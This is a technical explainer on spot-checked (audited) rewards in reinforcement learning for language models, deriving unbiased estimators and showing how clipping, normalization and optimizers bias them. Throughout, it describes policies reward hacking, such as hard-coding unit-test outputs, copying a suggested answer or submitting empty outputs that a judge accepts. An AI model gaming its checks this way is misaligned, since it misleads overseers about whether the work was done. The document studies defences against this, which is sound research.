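# Training procedures that keep spot-checked rewards unbiased

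## Spot-checked rewards and what it means for them to be unbiased

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the scores usually come from a quick automated check, such as unit tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another AI model acting as judge. Such a check can supply all of the many scores a training run needs. The judgement that developers actually care about is often much slower. For example, a security engineer may need an hour to read one code change properly.

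*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising AI, argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system, but cannot spend that long on every action. One response is spot-checking, in which an expert judges a small random fraction of the outputs and the training code multiplies each result by one over the probability of a check. If an output has a 1-in-32 chance of being checked, its result counts 32 times when the check happens. Averaged over the random draws, the rewards are the same as if the expert had judged every output. Survey statisticians have used this method, called inverse-probability scaling, since Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952.

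Training code compares rewards with each other, rescales them and cuts off extreme values before it updates any parameters. These steps may make the average update wrong even when the average reward is right.

An audit is an expert's judgement of one model output that was chosen at random with a known probability p, called the audit rate. A slow but reliable automatic verifier can take the expert's place. The expert reward is the reward an audit would give, which training is meant to maximize. The proxy reward is easy to compute and available for every output. An accepted error is an output that the proxy accepts and the expert would reject; some papers call it a hack.

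Better record-keeping cannot replace the audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the proxy's training record alone, however complete that record is. They compared a case where every accepted output is correct with one where some are wrong. If the proxy gives the same scores in both cases, training produces the same records, so any monitor using only those records raises an alarm equally often in both. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a proxy that checked only the last two digits. After training, the proxy accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

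### Counterfactual oversight

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early form of random expert checking in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it consults a human with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it consults one, it acts on its prediction of the feedback the human would have given. One person can supervise many machines this way, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds, because the verdict may arrive long after the action.

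Christiano's follow-up essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, restated the idea as a recipe for machine learning: label a random subset of the cases that the system meets, pick them only after the system has acted, and keep training on them. The essay's guarantee is that if the learner cannot predict the random choice, "there can't be any noticeable difference between the training and test data", so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must behave well on the others too. The system cannot behave well only under inspection, because when it acts, it has no information about which cases an expert will inspect. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* repeats the guarantee and lists problems that it leaves open. For instance, the system may behave badly while adjusting to a new kind of input, and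 training may yield a model that does not aim at a low loss on the current case.

This guarantee concerns which cases the expert sees. A pipeline could draw its audits with a perfect random number generator, satisfy Christiano's condition completely, and still shrink every verdict to a tenth of its proper weight. Unbiasedness concerns how the training code uses the verdicts. It means that the update, averaged over the random choice of audits, equals the full-audit update, the one that would result if the expert judged every output in the batch. Unbiasedness also depends on unpredictability, because the average is right only if an output's chance of an audit is p, whatever the output contains, and a model that could foresee its audits and adapt to them would break that condition.

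Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* relies explicitly on unbiasedness. It argues that when no small number of decisions matters much, it is enough to keep training on an unbiased estimate of how good the model's actions are. For convex losses, the total shortfall against an aligned model grows no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions, so the shortfall per decision shrinks toward zero as T grows. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them Christiano gives only heuristic reasons. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) built on the same argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, but in their scheme a debate between AI systems evaluates every answer and action during deployment. If occasional audits replace those debates, the training code has to make the estimate unbiased.

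In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues named the training problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), but its performance on all of them counts. They expected the simplest approach, ignoring the unlabelled episodes, to be very slow. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes in toy control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward on all of them.

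Researchers have since revived the name for language models. With 10% of the labels, *TraPO* (2025) came close to fully supervised performance, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surpassed fully supervised models. Where labels are missing, such methods use rewards that the model generates itself. In one common version, an answer earns a reward if it agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. These methods can work very well, but they have a different goal, and nothing in them keeps the average update equal to the one that full labelling would give.

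### From reward to parameter update

The model in training is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A policy gradient method estimates the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest, then moves the parameters a small step in that direction. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) writes the step as θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where θ is the parameters, α the learning rate and J the expected reward. To estimate the gradient, the code samples some responses and computes the gradient of each one's log-probability, called its score vector. It then multiplies each score vector by a number derived from the reward and adds up the results. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

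That number is normally the advantage, meaning how much better a response did than expected. Using advantages in place of raw rewards leaves the expected gradient the same and lowers its variance. The two algorithms that matter most here differ in where the expectation comes from:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to predict rewards. It also clips its objective, so that one batch gains nothing by moving a response's probability past a set ratio.
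- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response with the group's mean reward.

The centered advantage is a response's reward minus the group mean. Original GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step called group standard-deviation normalization (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The advantage is currently used both with and without this division, and *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) trains coding agents without it.

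Finally, an adaptive optimizer such as Adam turns the gradient into a parameter update. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter with large recent gradients moves less per unit of gradient.

### Why scaling by 1/p works

For output i, let wᵢ be the proxy reward and eᵢ the expert reward. Let mᵢ be 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

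Rᵢ = wᵢ + (mᵢ/p)(eᵢ − wᵢ),

and its second term is the audited correction. Write sᵢ for the score vector and Aᵢ for the centered advantage computed from the corrected rewards, so that the gradient estimate is G = Σ Aᵢsᵢ. Now hold the batch fixed and average over the audits only:

1. Since mᵢ equals 1 with probability p, the average of mᵢ/p is 1, and so E[Rᵢ] = wᵢ + (eᵢ − wᵢ) = eᵢ.
2. A centered advantage only adds and subtracts rewards with fixed coefficients, so E[Aᵢ] = eᵢ − ē, where ē is the group's mean expert reward.
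3. The score vectors do not depend on the audits, so E[G] = Σ (eᵢ − ē)sᵢ, which is the gradient under full auditing.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proves a version of this as a lemma. The proof does not assume that audits are independent, so a developer may audit single responses or whole groups. As long as every output keeps the same probability of an audit, this choice changes only the noise. The proxy reward cancels in the first line of the proof, so even a terrible proxy does not bias the average, though the choice of reward estimate greatly affects the variance.

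The result is an average over audits, with the sampled responses held fixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a GRPO variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the standard deviation to avoid biased gradients, but that bias would be there even if an expert judged every response. The result also covers only a single step from a given policy. The next batch comes from a policy that earlier audits have already changed, so the average trained model may not match the model that full auditing would have produced.

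### A running example

An example batch has 16 prompts with 16 responses each, or 256 outputs, the same shape Li and colleagues used in their experiments on LeetCode programming problems. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. The proxy accepts 128 outputs, including 13 that the expert would reject. The expert would agree with the proxy on the remaining 243 of the 256 outputs. The audit rate is 1/32.

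A training step then includes about 8 audits. About 4 of them fall on outputs that the proxy accepted, and these catch an average of 13/32, or about 0.4, errors per step. Each caught error gets a correction of (0 − 1) × 32 = −32, which lowers the output's reward from 1 to −31. The other audits confirm the proxy's reward and change nothing. The chance that a step catches no errors is (31/32)¹³, or about two thirds.

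| Accepted errors caught in a step | Share of steps | Total reward of the 13 accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | +13 |
| 1 | 28% | −19 |
| 2 or more | 6% | −51 or lower |
| Average over all steps | | 0 |

The average of 0 is what an expert who judged everything would have assigned, but it averages steps that treat all 13 accepted errors as successes with rarer steps that punish one or two of them very heavily. Li and colleagues had an easier case. In their LeetCode runs, they audited a third of the accepted outputs at a stage when about a quarter of all outputs were accepted errors, so they caught many errors in an ordinary step. The running example covers the case where expert time is really scarce.

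### Where the guarantee breaks

In the example, an accepted error has a corrected reward of +1 in 31 draws out of 32 and −31 in the remaining one, which averages to 0. If the code limits every reward to the range from −5 to 5 to guard against outliers, the average becomes (31 × 1 − 5)/32, or about +0.81. The accepted error then earns, on average, about four fifths of the reward of a correct answer, even though the audits made no mistakes.

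The average of f(x) equals f of the average for every distribution of x only if f is linear up to a constant. When the randomness is mild, the difference can be small enough to ignore. Here it is large, because all the information about the error is in one rare, extreme value, and much of training code is designed to limit such values. Multiplying the reward by a factor introduces no bias if the factor is fixed before the audits (a weight based on response length, for example), but it generally introduces bias if the code computes the factor from the audited rewards.

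In the order in which a reward passes through a typical pipeline, these are the steps at risk:

1. Reward processing. Limits on the reward, or rescaling by running statistics, shrink the −31 directly.
2. Minibatch construction. Many pipelines drop groups according to their rewards. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* keeps a group only if its mean reward lies strictly between 0 and 1. With corrected rewards, that test would throw out every group that contains a catch, since a single −31 among 16 responses pulls the mean down to −1 or below.
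3. Advantage computation. Group standard-deviation normalization divides by a number that the catch itself inflates. PPO code has its own versions of the problem: the implementation in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) normalizes advantages and clips the loss of the value network.
4. Clipping in the loss. PPO and GRPO cap changes in a response's probability, with an upper cap for positive advantages and a lower one for negative advantages. A catch typically flips the sign, so the audit determines which cap applies. This has no effect on the first update from a batch, when no probability has changed yet, but it matters from the second update on.
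5. Gradient clipping. If the whole gradient exceeds a set length, the code scales it down. Steps with a catch tend to have the longest gradients.
6. The optimizer. Adam divides by a running measure of gradient size that includes the current gradient, so a step with a catch partly cancels its own correction.

These settings are all ordinary. Li and colleagues used gradient clipping, loss clipping and AdamW, a variant of Adam, in both of their environments. They note that group standard-deviation normalization invalidates their lemma, and that gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers bias the parameter step even when the gradient is unbiased.

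### Three standards for a repair

The strictest standard is exact unbiasedness of the update, which means that the change in the parameters, averaged over the audits, equals the full-audit update. Plain gradient descent on centered advantages, with no clipping, meets this standard on the first update from a batch because the step is the gradient times a constant. The full-audit update depends on the pipeline, so if a developer keeps group standard-deviation normalization, an estimator has to match the update with that normalization included.

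A weaker standard requires only that the average update point in the right direction, meaning that it equals the full-audit update times some positive constant. Suppose the code discards all unaudited outputs, gives the audited ones their raw expert rewards, and averages their gradient contributions over the number of audits in that step. When a step has at least one audit, the audited outputs are a fair sample of the batch, and when it has none, the parameters don't change. The average update therefore equals the update from raw expert rewards on the whole batch, times the probability of at least one audit. That probability is 0.9997 in the running example. At an audit rate of 1/256 it would be 0.63, which amounts to a lower learning rate, so a developer can offset it by raising the learning rate. The constant must be the same for everything in the update. If the code halves the audited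 corrections but leaves the proxy rewards at full strength, an accepted error averages +0.5 instead of 0, and changing the learning rate can't fix that.

Other procedures come with no guarantee. Their average update may point in a different direction, possibly toward the accepted errors, though they can still train well. Li and colleagues propose low-pass budgeted audits, which audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest proxy-accepted responses, until the budget runs out. They knowingly accept a biased update to reduce noise. In one of their two environments, the resulting models were more accurate than those trained with either of two unbiased corrections at the same budget. Exact unbiasedness constrains only the average update. In the running example, an exactly unbiased update still treats every accepted error as a success in two steps out of three.

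## Choosing how the expert's verdict enters the reward

Many reward formulas have the right average over audits, but some are far noisier than others. With about 8 audits in a step, a developer has two unbiased options: reward only the audited outputs, or use the audits to correct the proxy. In the running example, the first has nearly eight times the variance of the second. A developer could also use the audits to measure how often the proxy is wrong and adjust every score by those error rates. This avoids the large random corrections, but it stops working when the policy learns to exploit the proxy.

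### Rewarding audited outputs or correcting the proxy

The simplest formula ignores the proxy. An audited output gets its expert reward times 1/p, and every other output gets zero:

Rᵢ = (mᵢ/p)eᵢ.

This is the verdict-only reward. The alternative is the corrected proxy, the formula Rᵢ = wᵢ + (mᵢ/p)(eᵢ − wᵢ) from the previous section. Both are cases of a more general formula. Let gᵢ be any guess at the expert reward that the code makes without using the current step's audits. Then

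Rᵢ = gᵢ + (mᵢ/p)(eᵢ − gᵢ)

averages to eᵢ for the same reason as before. The verdict-only reward guesses 0 for every output, and the corrected proxy guesses the proxy reward. The quality of the guess affects only the variance:

1. The audit indicator mᵢ has variance p(1 − p), so mᵢ/p has variance (1 − p)/p. At an audit rate of 1/32, this is 31.
2. For a given output, mᵢ/p is the only random quantity in Rᵢ, and its coefficient is eᵢ − gᵢ. The variance of Rᵢ over audits is therefore (eᵢ − gᵢ)²(1 − p)/p.
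3. For an output drawn at random from the batch, the variance of the expert rewards comes on top: Var(R) = Var(e) + E[(e − g)²](1 − p)/p.

Var(e) would be present even if the expert judged every output, and the rest of the variance is audit noise. In the running example, the expert would approve 115 of the 256 outputs, so Var(e) is 0.449 × 0.551, or about 0.25. The verdict-only guess of 0 is wrong for all 115 approved outputs, which gives audit noise of 115/256 × 31 ≈ 13.9 and a total variance of about 14.2. The proxy is wrong for only 13 outputs, which gives audit noise of 13/256 × 31 ≈ 1.6 and a total variance of about 1.8.

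The two rewards also differ in which outputs receive noisy rewards. Under the verdict-only reward, a correct output earns 32 if it is audited and 0 otherwise, so in a typical step more than 110 of the 115 correct outputs earn the same as failures. In about 60% of the groups of 16 responses, no response is audited, so every response earns 0 and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The corrected proxy always gives a correct output a reward of 1, and only the 13 accepted errors have random rewards.

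Reward variance is a convenient stand-in for the gradient noise that matters in training. With centered advantages, the gradient estimate equals Σ Rᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score vector in the output's group. If audits are independent, their contribution to the gradient's variance is

((1 − p)/p) Σ (eᵢ − gᵢ)² ‖sᵢ − s̄‖².

A wrong guess therefore adds more noise to the gradient when the output's score vector is far from its group's average. If a proxy fails mostly on unusual outputs, the gradient may be noisier than one would expect from the proxy's error rate.

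Li and colleagues also let the developer choose the value c of a caught error. If a is the reward for acceptance and p is the probability of an audit, an accepted error receives a + (c − a)/p when an audit catches it and a otherwise, which averages to c. If c is below 0, accepted errors earn less on average than honest failures. The estimate is still unbiased, but its target is the reward that a full audit with that penalty would give.

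### When the proxy is poor

The corrected proxy has less audit noise than the verdict-only reward exactly when E[(e − w)²] is smaller than E[e²]. For rewards of 0 and 1, this means the proxy makes fewer mistakes than there are outputs the expert would approve. When the policy learns to exploit the proxy, the proxy makes more mistakes, so the corrected proxy gets noisier and the inequality can reverse. Suppose later in training the proxy still accepts 128 outputs, but the expert would approve only 20 of them. The corrected proxy then has audit noise of 108/256 × 31 ≈ 13.1, against 2.4 for the verdict-only reward.

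A developer without a proxy can still do better than guessing 0. In the original running example, guessing 0.45 for every output, which is close to the average expert reward, cuts the audit noise from 13.9 to 7.7. Subtracting the group mean afterwards does not have the same effect, because the code has already multiplied the audited rewards by 32.

A weight λ on the proxy covers the range between ignoring it and trusting it fully:

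Rᵢ = λwᵢ + (mᵢ/p)(eᵢ − λwᵢ).

Setting λ to 0 gives the verdict-only reward, and setting it to 1 gives the corrected proxy. The two λwᵢ terms cancel on average, so every fixed λ gives an unbiased reward. Minimizing E[(e − λw)²] gives the best weight, λ = E[ew]/E[w²]. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this weight is the share of proxy-accepted outputs that the expert would approve.

| Batch | Verdict only (λ = 0) | Corrected proxy (λ = 1) | Best weight |
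|---|---|---|---|
| 115 correct outputs, 13 accepted errors | 13.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 (λ = 0.90) |
| 20 correct outputs, 108 accepted errors | 2.4 | 13.1 | 2.0 (λ = 0.16) |

The numbers are audit noise per output. Tuning the weight gains little over λ = 1 when the proxy is good. Tuning mainly protects against a proxy that gets worse during training.

### Where the weight comes from

The weight comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for estimating an average from many machine predictions and a few human labels. The basic method averages the predictions, then subtracts the average gap between prediction and label on the labelled cases. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by λ. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analysed both for the case where an AI judge supplies the predictions. They proved that for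 yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest possible variance when there are many labels. In their simulations, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, tuning made confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the basic method's.

In general, the best guess is the expected human label given the judge's output. A single weight is enough to represent this for a yes-or-no judge, but may not be for graded scores. In a simulation with three-level ratings, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by fitting a flexible curve from ratings to labels. A developer whose proxy gives scores from 1 to 10 could do the same and use the fitted value as gᵢ.

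The code must set the weight λ without using the audits it is about to apply. Suppose it sets λ at each step to the share of that step's audited, proxy-accepted outputs that the expert approved, or to 1 if there were none. Catching an error then lowers λ, which shrinks the penalty for that error. In the running example, an accepted error would receive an average reward of about +0.2 instead of 0. Estimating λ from earlier steps avoids this problem because the new audits are independent of the old ones. Fifty steps give about 200 audits of accepted outputs, enough to estimate λ to within a few percentage points. If the policy has changed since then, the outdated λ adds noise but no bias.

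The idea of correcting predictions with a few labels is much older than prediction-powered inference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace it to survey sampling in the 1970s and later work on missing data. They apply it to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. They first compute the loss with AI labels on a large set of pairs. On a smaller human-labelled set, they compute the loss with both AI and human labels, then subtract the average difference, AI minus human, from the first loss. Because they correct the loss itself, its nonlinear dependence on the model's probabilities introduces no bias. If the human-labelled responses came from a different model, they also have to reweight those responses by how likely each model was to write them. Random audits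 of the current batch don't need this reweighting.

### Correcting every score by the proxy's error rates

A developer could instead use the audits only to measure the proxy. Suppose the proxy accepts a wrong output with probability ρ⁺, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, the false-negative rate. If these rates are the same for all outputs, a wrong output has an average proxy reward of ρ⁺ and a correct one 1 − ρ⁻. A shift and a rescaling move these averages to 0 and 1:

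êᵢ = (wᵢ − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, built this formula into GRPO. They proved that with centered advantages, random errors multiply the average gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, so the correction's factor of 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) restores the gradient's length. If the two rates add up to more than 1, the multiplier is negative and training on the uncorrected proxy moves the policy away from correct outputs. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, also study when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

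The correction formula alone has no effect under group standard-deviation normalization, because shifting and rescaling all rewards in a group leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. They base this estimate on the variance of the corrected rewards minus the part that random errors add.

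They tested the method on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, with reward models as proxies. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and measured how often each reward model misjudged the results. One model had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. With that model as the proxy and no standard-deviation normalization, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 6.7 percentage points, from 52.5% to 59.2%. This was the largest gain with a real reward model. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

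These gains are weaker evidence for the correction than they appear. El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of rates for all prompts, so subtracting the group mean removes the shift and leaves the ordinary centered proxy rewards multiplied by a constant, about 1.7 in the best case above. A developer could get the same effect by strengthening the reward relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The paper's runs with standard-deviation normalization also suggest that results varied considerably for other reasons. In one comparison, the researchers applied the formula but normalized by the corrected rewards' own standard deviation, which by their argument leaves the advantages unchanged. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other.

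### Error rates that depend on the output

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the error rates are the same for every output. In the running example, the expert would reject 141 outputs, of which the proxy accepts 13, so ρ⁺ is 9.2% and ρ⁻ is 0. The formula gives every accepted output a reward of 1 and every rejected output about −0.10. The rewards add up to 115, the number of correct outputs, but each of the 13 wrong outputs that the proxy accepts still earns 1, the same as a correct output.

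If the proxy made its mistakes at random, this would not matter much. A wrong answer would pass on some attempts and fail on others, and its reward would average 0 over many attempts. Now suppose that all 13 errors come from the same trick, such as hard-coding the outputs that the unit tests expect. If the trick always passes, the false-positive rate is 100% for the trick and 0% for other wrong answers. Every use of the trick earns a reward of 1, so training makes it more common.

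Remeasuring the rates during training makes this worse. In the batch with 108 accepted errors, the false-positive rate is 108/236, or 46%. The formula now multiplies the centered proxy rewards by 1.8, so the policy moves toward the trick faster than it would without correction.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved the corresponding general result for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. Independent reward noise that averages zero leaves the gradient unbiased and adds variance at most proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of sampled attempts. A reward error that depends on the output generally adds a fixed error to the gradient that more attempts cannot remove. Audit noise in the corrected proxy also averages zero for each output, so sampling more attempts at the same audit rate reduces its effect on the gradient. By contrast, the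 formula based on error rates leaves the trick's reward wrong by 1 every time.

Training experiments have found a similar difference. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined checkers that consistently misjudge outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stopped improving or collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, includes one where the policy found outputs that an AI judge wrongly accepted. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. Correcting the judge's verdicts for its average error rates would still have given each accepted empty output a reward of 1.

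The calibration in *Noise-corrected GRPO* would probably miss such a trick, because its wrong answers were correct answers with altered numbers. Random audits of the policy's own outputs can reveal it, but averaging the results into a single rate discards the information about which outputs were wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest estimating rates separately by prompt or difficulty. That would help if some problems are harder to check, but not if the policy can choose between honest and dishonest answers to the same problem.

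Even when the rates are constant, this is a noisy way to estimate an average. Chen and colleagues proved that the classical Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses error rates, always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference when the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also compared Rogan–Gladen with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, on human votes between chatbot answers, with 10% of the votes labelled. The 90% confidence intervals for a win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. For error rates that vary between examples, they propose an extension that again adds a correction from labelled cases to a prediction.

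### Backward and forward corrections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two corrections from the same model of random errors. The backward correction debiases the reward, as the formula above does, and gives an unbiased estimate of the error-free gradient, but it requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate and reweights the score vectors so that the average update points in the direction of the error-free gradient.

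The false-negative rate ρ⁻ is enough to correct the direction of the update. An accepted output gets the weight ρ⁻, and a rejected one gets −(1 − ρ⁻). The average weight is then (1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ − ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) = 0 for a correct output and ρ⁺ρ⁻ − (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻) = −(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) for a wrong one. On average, the update leaves correct outputs alone and pushes all wrong outputs down equally hard, which has the same direction as pushing correct outputs up. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ changes only the length of the update.

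These weights equal the proxy reward minus the constant 1 − ρ⁻, so subtracting a group mean from them would recover the ordinary centered proxy rewards. As long as the error rates are constant, the update from the uncorrected proxy already points in the right direction on average, and a correction can only change the update's length and noise.

In experiments on mathematics, Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training. The forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. They also estimated the false-negative rate during training through an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This can recover a correct answer such as 12/36, rejected because the reference answer was 1/3, but it misses wrong answers that the checker accepted. Like the backward correction, the forward correction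 never penalizes a trick that always passes, because the trick always gets the weight ρ⁻, which is never negative.

### An unbiased verified return in practice

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, used the general formula with a learned guess. After each episode, the code buys an expert check of the outcome with a fixed probability ρ. Wang calls this check a verification and uses the word audit for something else, but it is an audit in the sense used here. The reward at the end of the episode is

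R = g + (V/ρ)(Y − g),

where Y is the true outcome, V is 1 if a check took place and 0 otherwise, and g is a neural network's prediction of the outcome. Wang proved that R averages to Y and has variance (1/ρ − 1)(Y − g)², under two conditions. The code must draw V independently of the episode, and g may depend only on the current episode and on parameters fitted to earlier data. The training code therefore records g before it updates the network, and it blocks gradients from flowing through the reward.

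Wang compared several reward formulas on a task with a known exploit. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, solved arithmetic problems in which "a classmate" suggested an answer that was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a learned estimate of correctness, and the other half was a bonus for matching the classmate. The training algorithm compared each response with the other responses to the same prompt. Wang ran each formula three times, with 25,600 responses per run.

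| Reward | Final accuracy, 5% checked | Average accuracy during training, 5% checked | Average accuracy during training, 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reward replaces proxy, no scaling | 0.320 | 0.423 | 0.637 |
| Verdict only | 0.975 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| Corrected proxy | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.953 |
| Corrected proxy, recalibrated on earlier checks | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.958 |

With the proxy alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318 as the model learned to copy the classmate almost every time. In two of the three runs, accuracy was highest before training began. Checking all responses gave a final accuracy of 0.982. With 5% of responses checked, replacing the proxy reward with the expert reward on those responses, without scaling by 1/ρ, barely helped. Under that rule, an accepted error in the running example would still receive an average reward of +0.97.

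All the unbiased formulas reached high final accuracy with 5% of responses checked. The differences in final accuracy are small given only three runs each, but the differences in learning speed match the variance formula. The corrected proxy learned faster than the verdict-only reward, even though half of the proxy was a bonus for copying. The recalibrated version also checked some kinds of response more often than others, so recalibration may not account for all of its lead. A version with the uneven checking but no recalibration had an average accuracy of 0.942.

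The faster learning relied on 4,096 expert-checked responses that Wang had used to build the learned half of the proxy, which the verdict-only reward did not need. The recalibrated version at 5% used 5,384 checks in total, including these, about as many as the 5,060 used by the verdict-only reward at 20%. The recalibrated version still learned slightly faster, with an average accuracy of 0.949 against 0.936.

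Wang states that the guarantee for the paper's main algorithm, which trains with PPO, covers the final reward but not the whole training procedure. Even with exact rewards, PPO's clipped objective and repeated passes over the same batch introduce bias. Computing advantages partly from the value network's predictions of future reward also introduces bias. The policy shares an encoder with the value network and the networks that predict outcomes and hidden events, so their losses change the policy too.

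## Building minibatches that always contain audited samples

Training code often splits a batch into minibatches and updates the model after each one. In the running example, a minibatch of 64 outputs (four prompts with 16 responses each) has two audits on average. If the code decides on each audit independently, about 13% of minibatches and 60% of the 16-response groups have no audits. A developer can avoid minibatches without audits by auditing exactly two outputs in each. This leaves the average update unchanged and lowers the noise, though only slightly when the proxy is good.

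### Drawing a fixed number of audits

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the batch into minibatches before choosing any audits, and keep the responses to each prompt together.
2. In each minibatch of N outputs, choose n at random without replacement. Every output then has an audit probability of n/N, here 2/64 = 1/32.
3. Record this probability before any verdicts arrive.
4. Multiply each audited correction by N/n.

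If the target number of audits is not a whole number, the code can randomize the rounding. In one experiment, Li and colleagues wanted to audit 40% of 32 groups, or 12.8 groups per step. They audited 12 groups and added a thirteenth with probability 0.8, so each group's audit probability was exactly 40%.

The code should draw audited outputs separately in each minibatch. If it drew 8 outputs from the whole batch of 256, a given minibatch would still have no audits about 10% of the time. The draws in one minibatch would also affect the audit probability in later ones. If none of the 8 audits fell in the first minibatch, each remaining output would have an audit probability of 8/192, or 1/24. The first update would already have changed the policy, and a factor of 32 would be too large for the new policy. With separate draws, the probability is 1/32 regardless of earlier draws.

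### Quotas for different kinds of output

With two audits per minibatch and a proxy that accepts half the outputs, both audits fall on rejected outputs about a quarter of the time. Stratified sampling prevents this by sorting the outputs into groups called strata, for instance by prompt type or proxy score, and drawing a fixed number from each. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) proved that stratified minibatches give an unbiased gradient for any division of the data, and *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling* (2014) had already used them to train classifiers faster. Stratifying reduces noise most when the outputs within each stratum are alike, because it then matters less which one the expert checks.

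Each stratum needs its own scaling factor. Suppose a minibatch has 40 accepted and 24 rejected outputs, and the code audits one of each. The audit probabilities are 1/40 and 1/24, so the factors are 40 and 24. If the code used 32 for both, an incorrect output that the proxy accepted would receive an average reward of 1 − 32/40 = 0.2 instead of 0, and a correct output that the proxy rejected would average 32/24 ≈ 1.33 instead of 1.

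Every stratum also needs some chance of an audit. At a rate of 1/32, a stratum of 5 outputs should get 0.16 audits, which ordinary rounding turns into zero. The code can instead audit one of the 5 at random with probability 5/32, or always audit one at random and record a probability of 1/5 for each output. A developer may also choose unequal probabilities to find more errors with the same number of audits.

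### Why quotas leave the average unchanged

The lemma that Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 also applies to corrections other than scaling by 1/p. With centered advantages, the expected gradient depends on the audit design only through each output's audit probability and correction. Output i has reward Rᵢ = wᵢ + mᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is its reward without an audit, mᵢ is 1 if it is audited and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the amount an audit adds. If πᵢ is the probability of an audit, then E[Rᵢ] = wᵢ + πᵢdᵢ, because dᵢ does not depend on which outputs the code selects. The rest of the proof is unchanged, because the centered advantages and the gradient are still sums of rewards with fixed coefficients.

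The audits affect the result only through the products πᵢdᵢ. The proof doesn't depend on the probability that two particular outputs are both audited. If each πᵢ stays the same, auditing a fixed number of outputs or whole groups changes only these joint probabilities. For the corrected proxy, dᵢ = (eᵢ − wᵢ)/πᵢ, so πᵢdᵢ = eᵢ − wᵢ and the expected gradient equals the full-audit gradient. The lemma also covers unscaled penalties, so two designs with the same penalty and audit probabilities have the same expected gradient, although it may differ from the full-audit gradient. The lemma does not hold when dividing by the group's standard deviation.

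*Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) saves computation by training on only an opening stretch of random length from each response. This is an extreme case of dependent selection, because dropping one token means dropping all later ones. Dividing each token's loss by the probability of keeping that token still gives an unbiased gradient, but the dependence raises the variance, especially when early cuts are likely.

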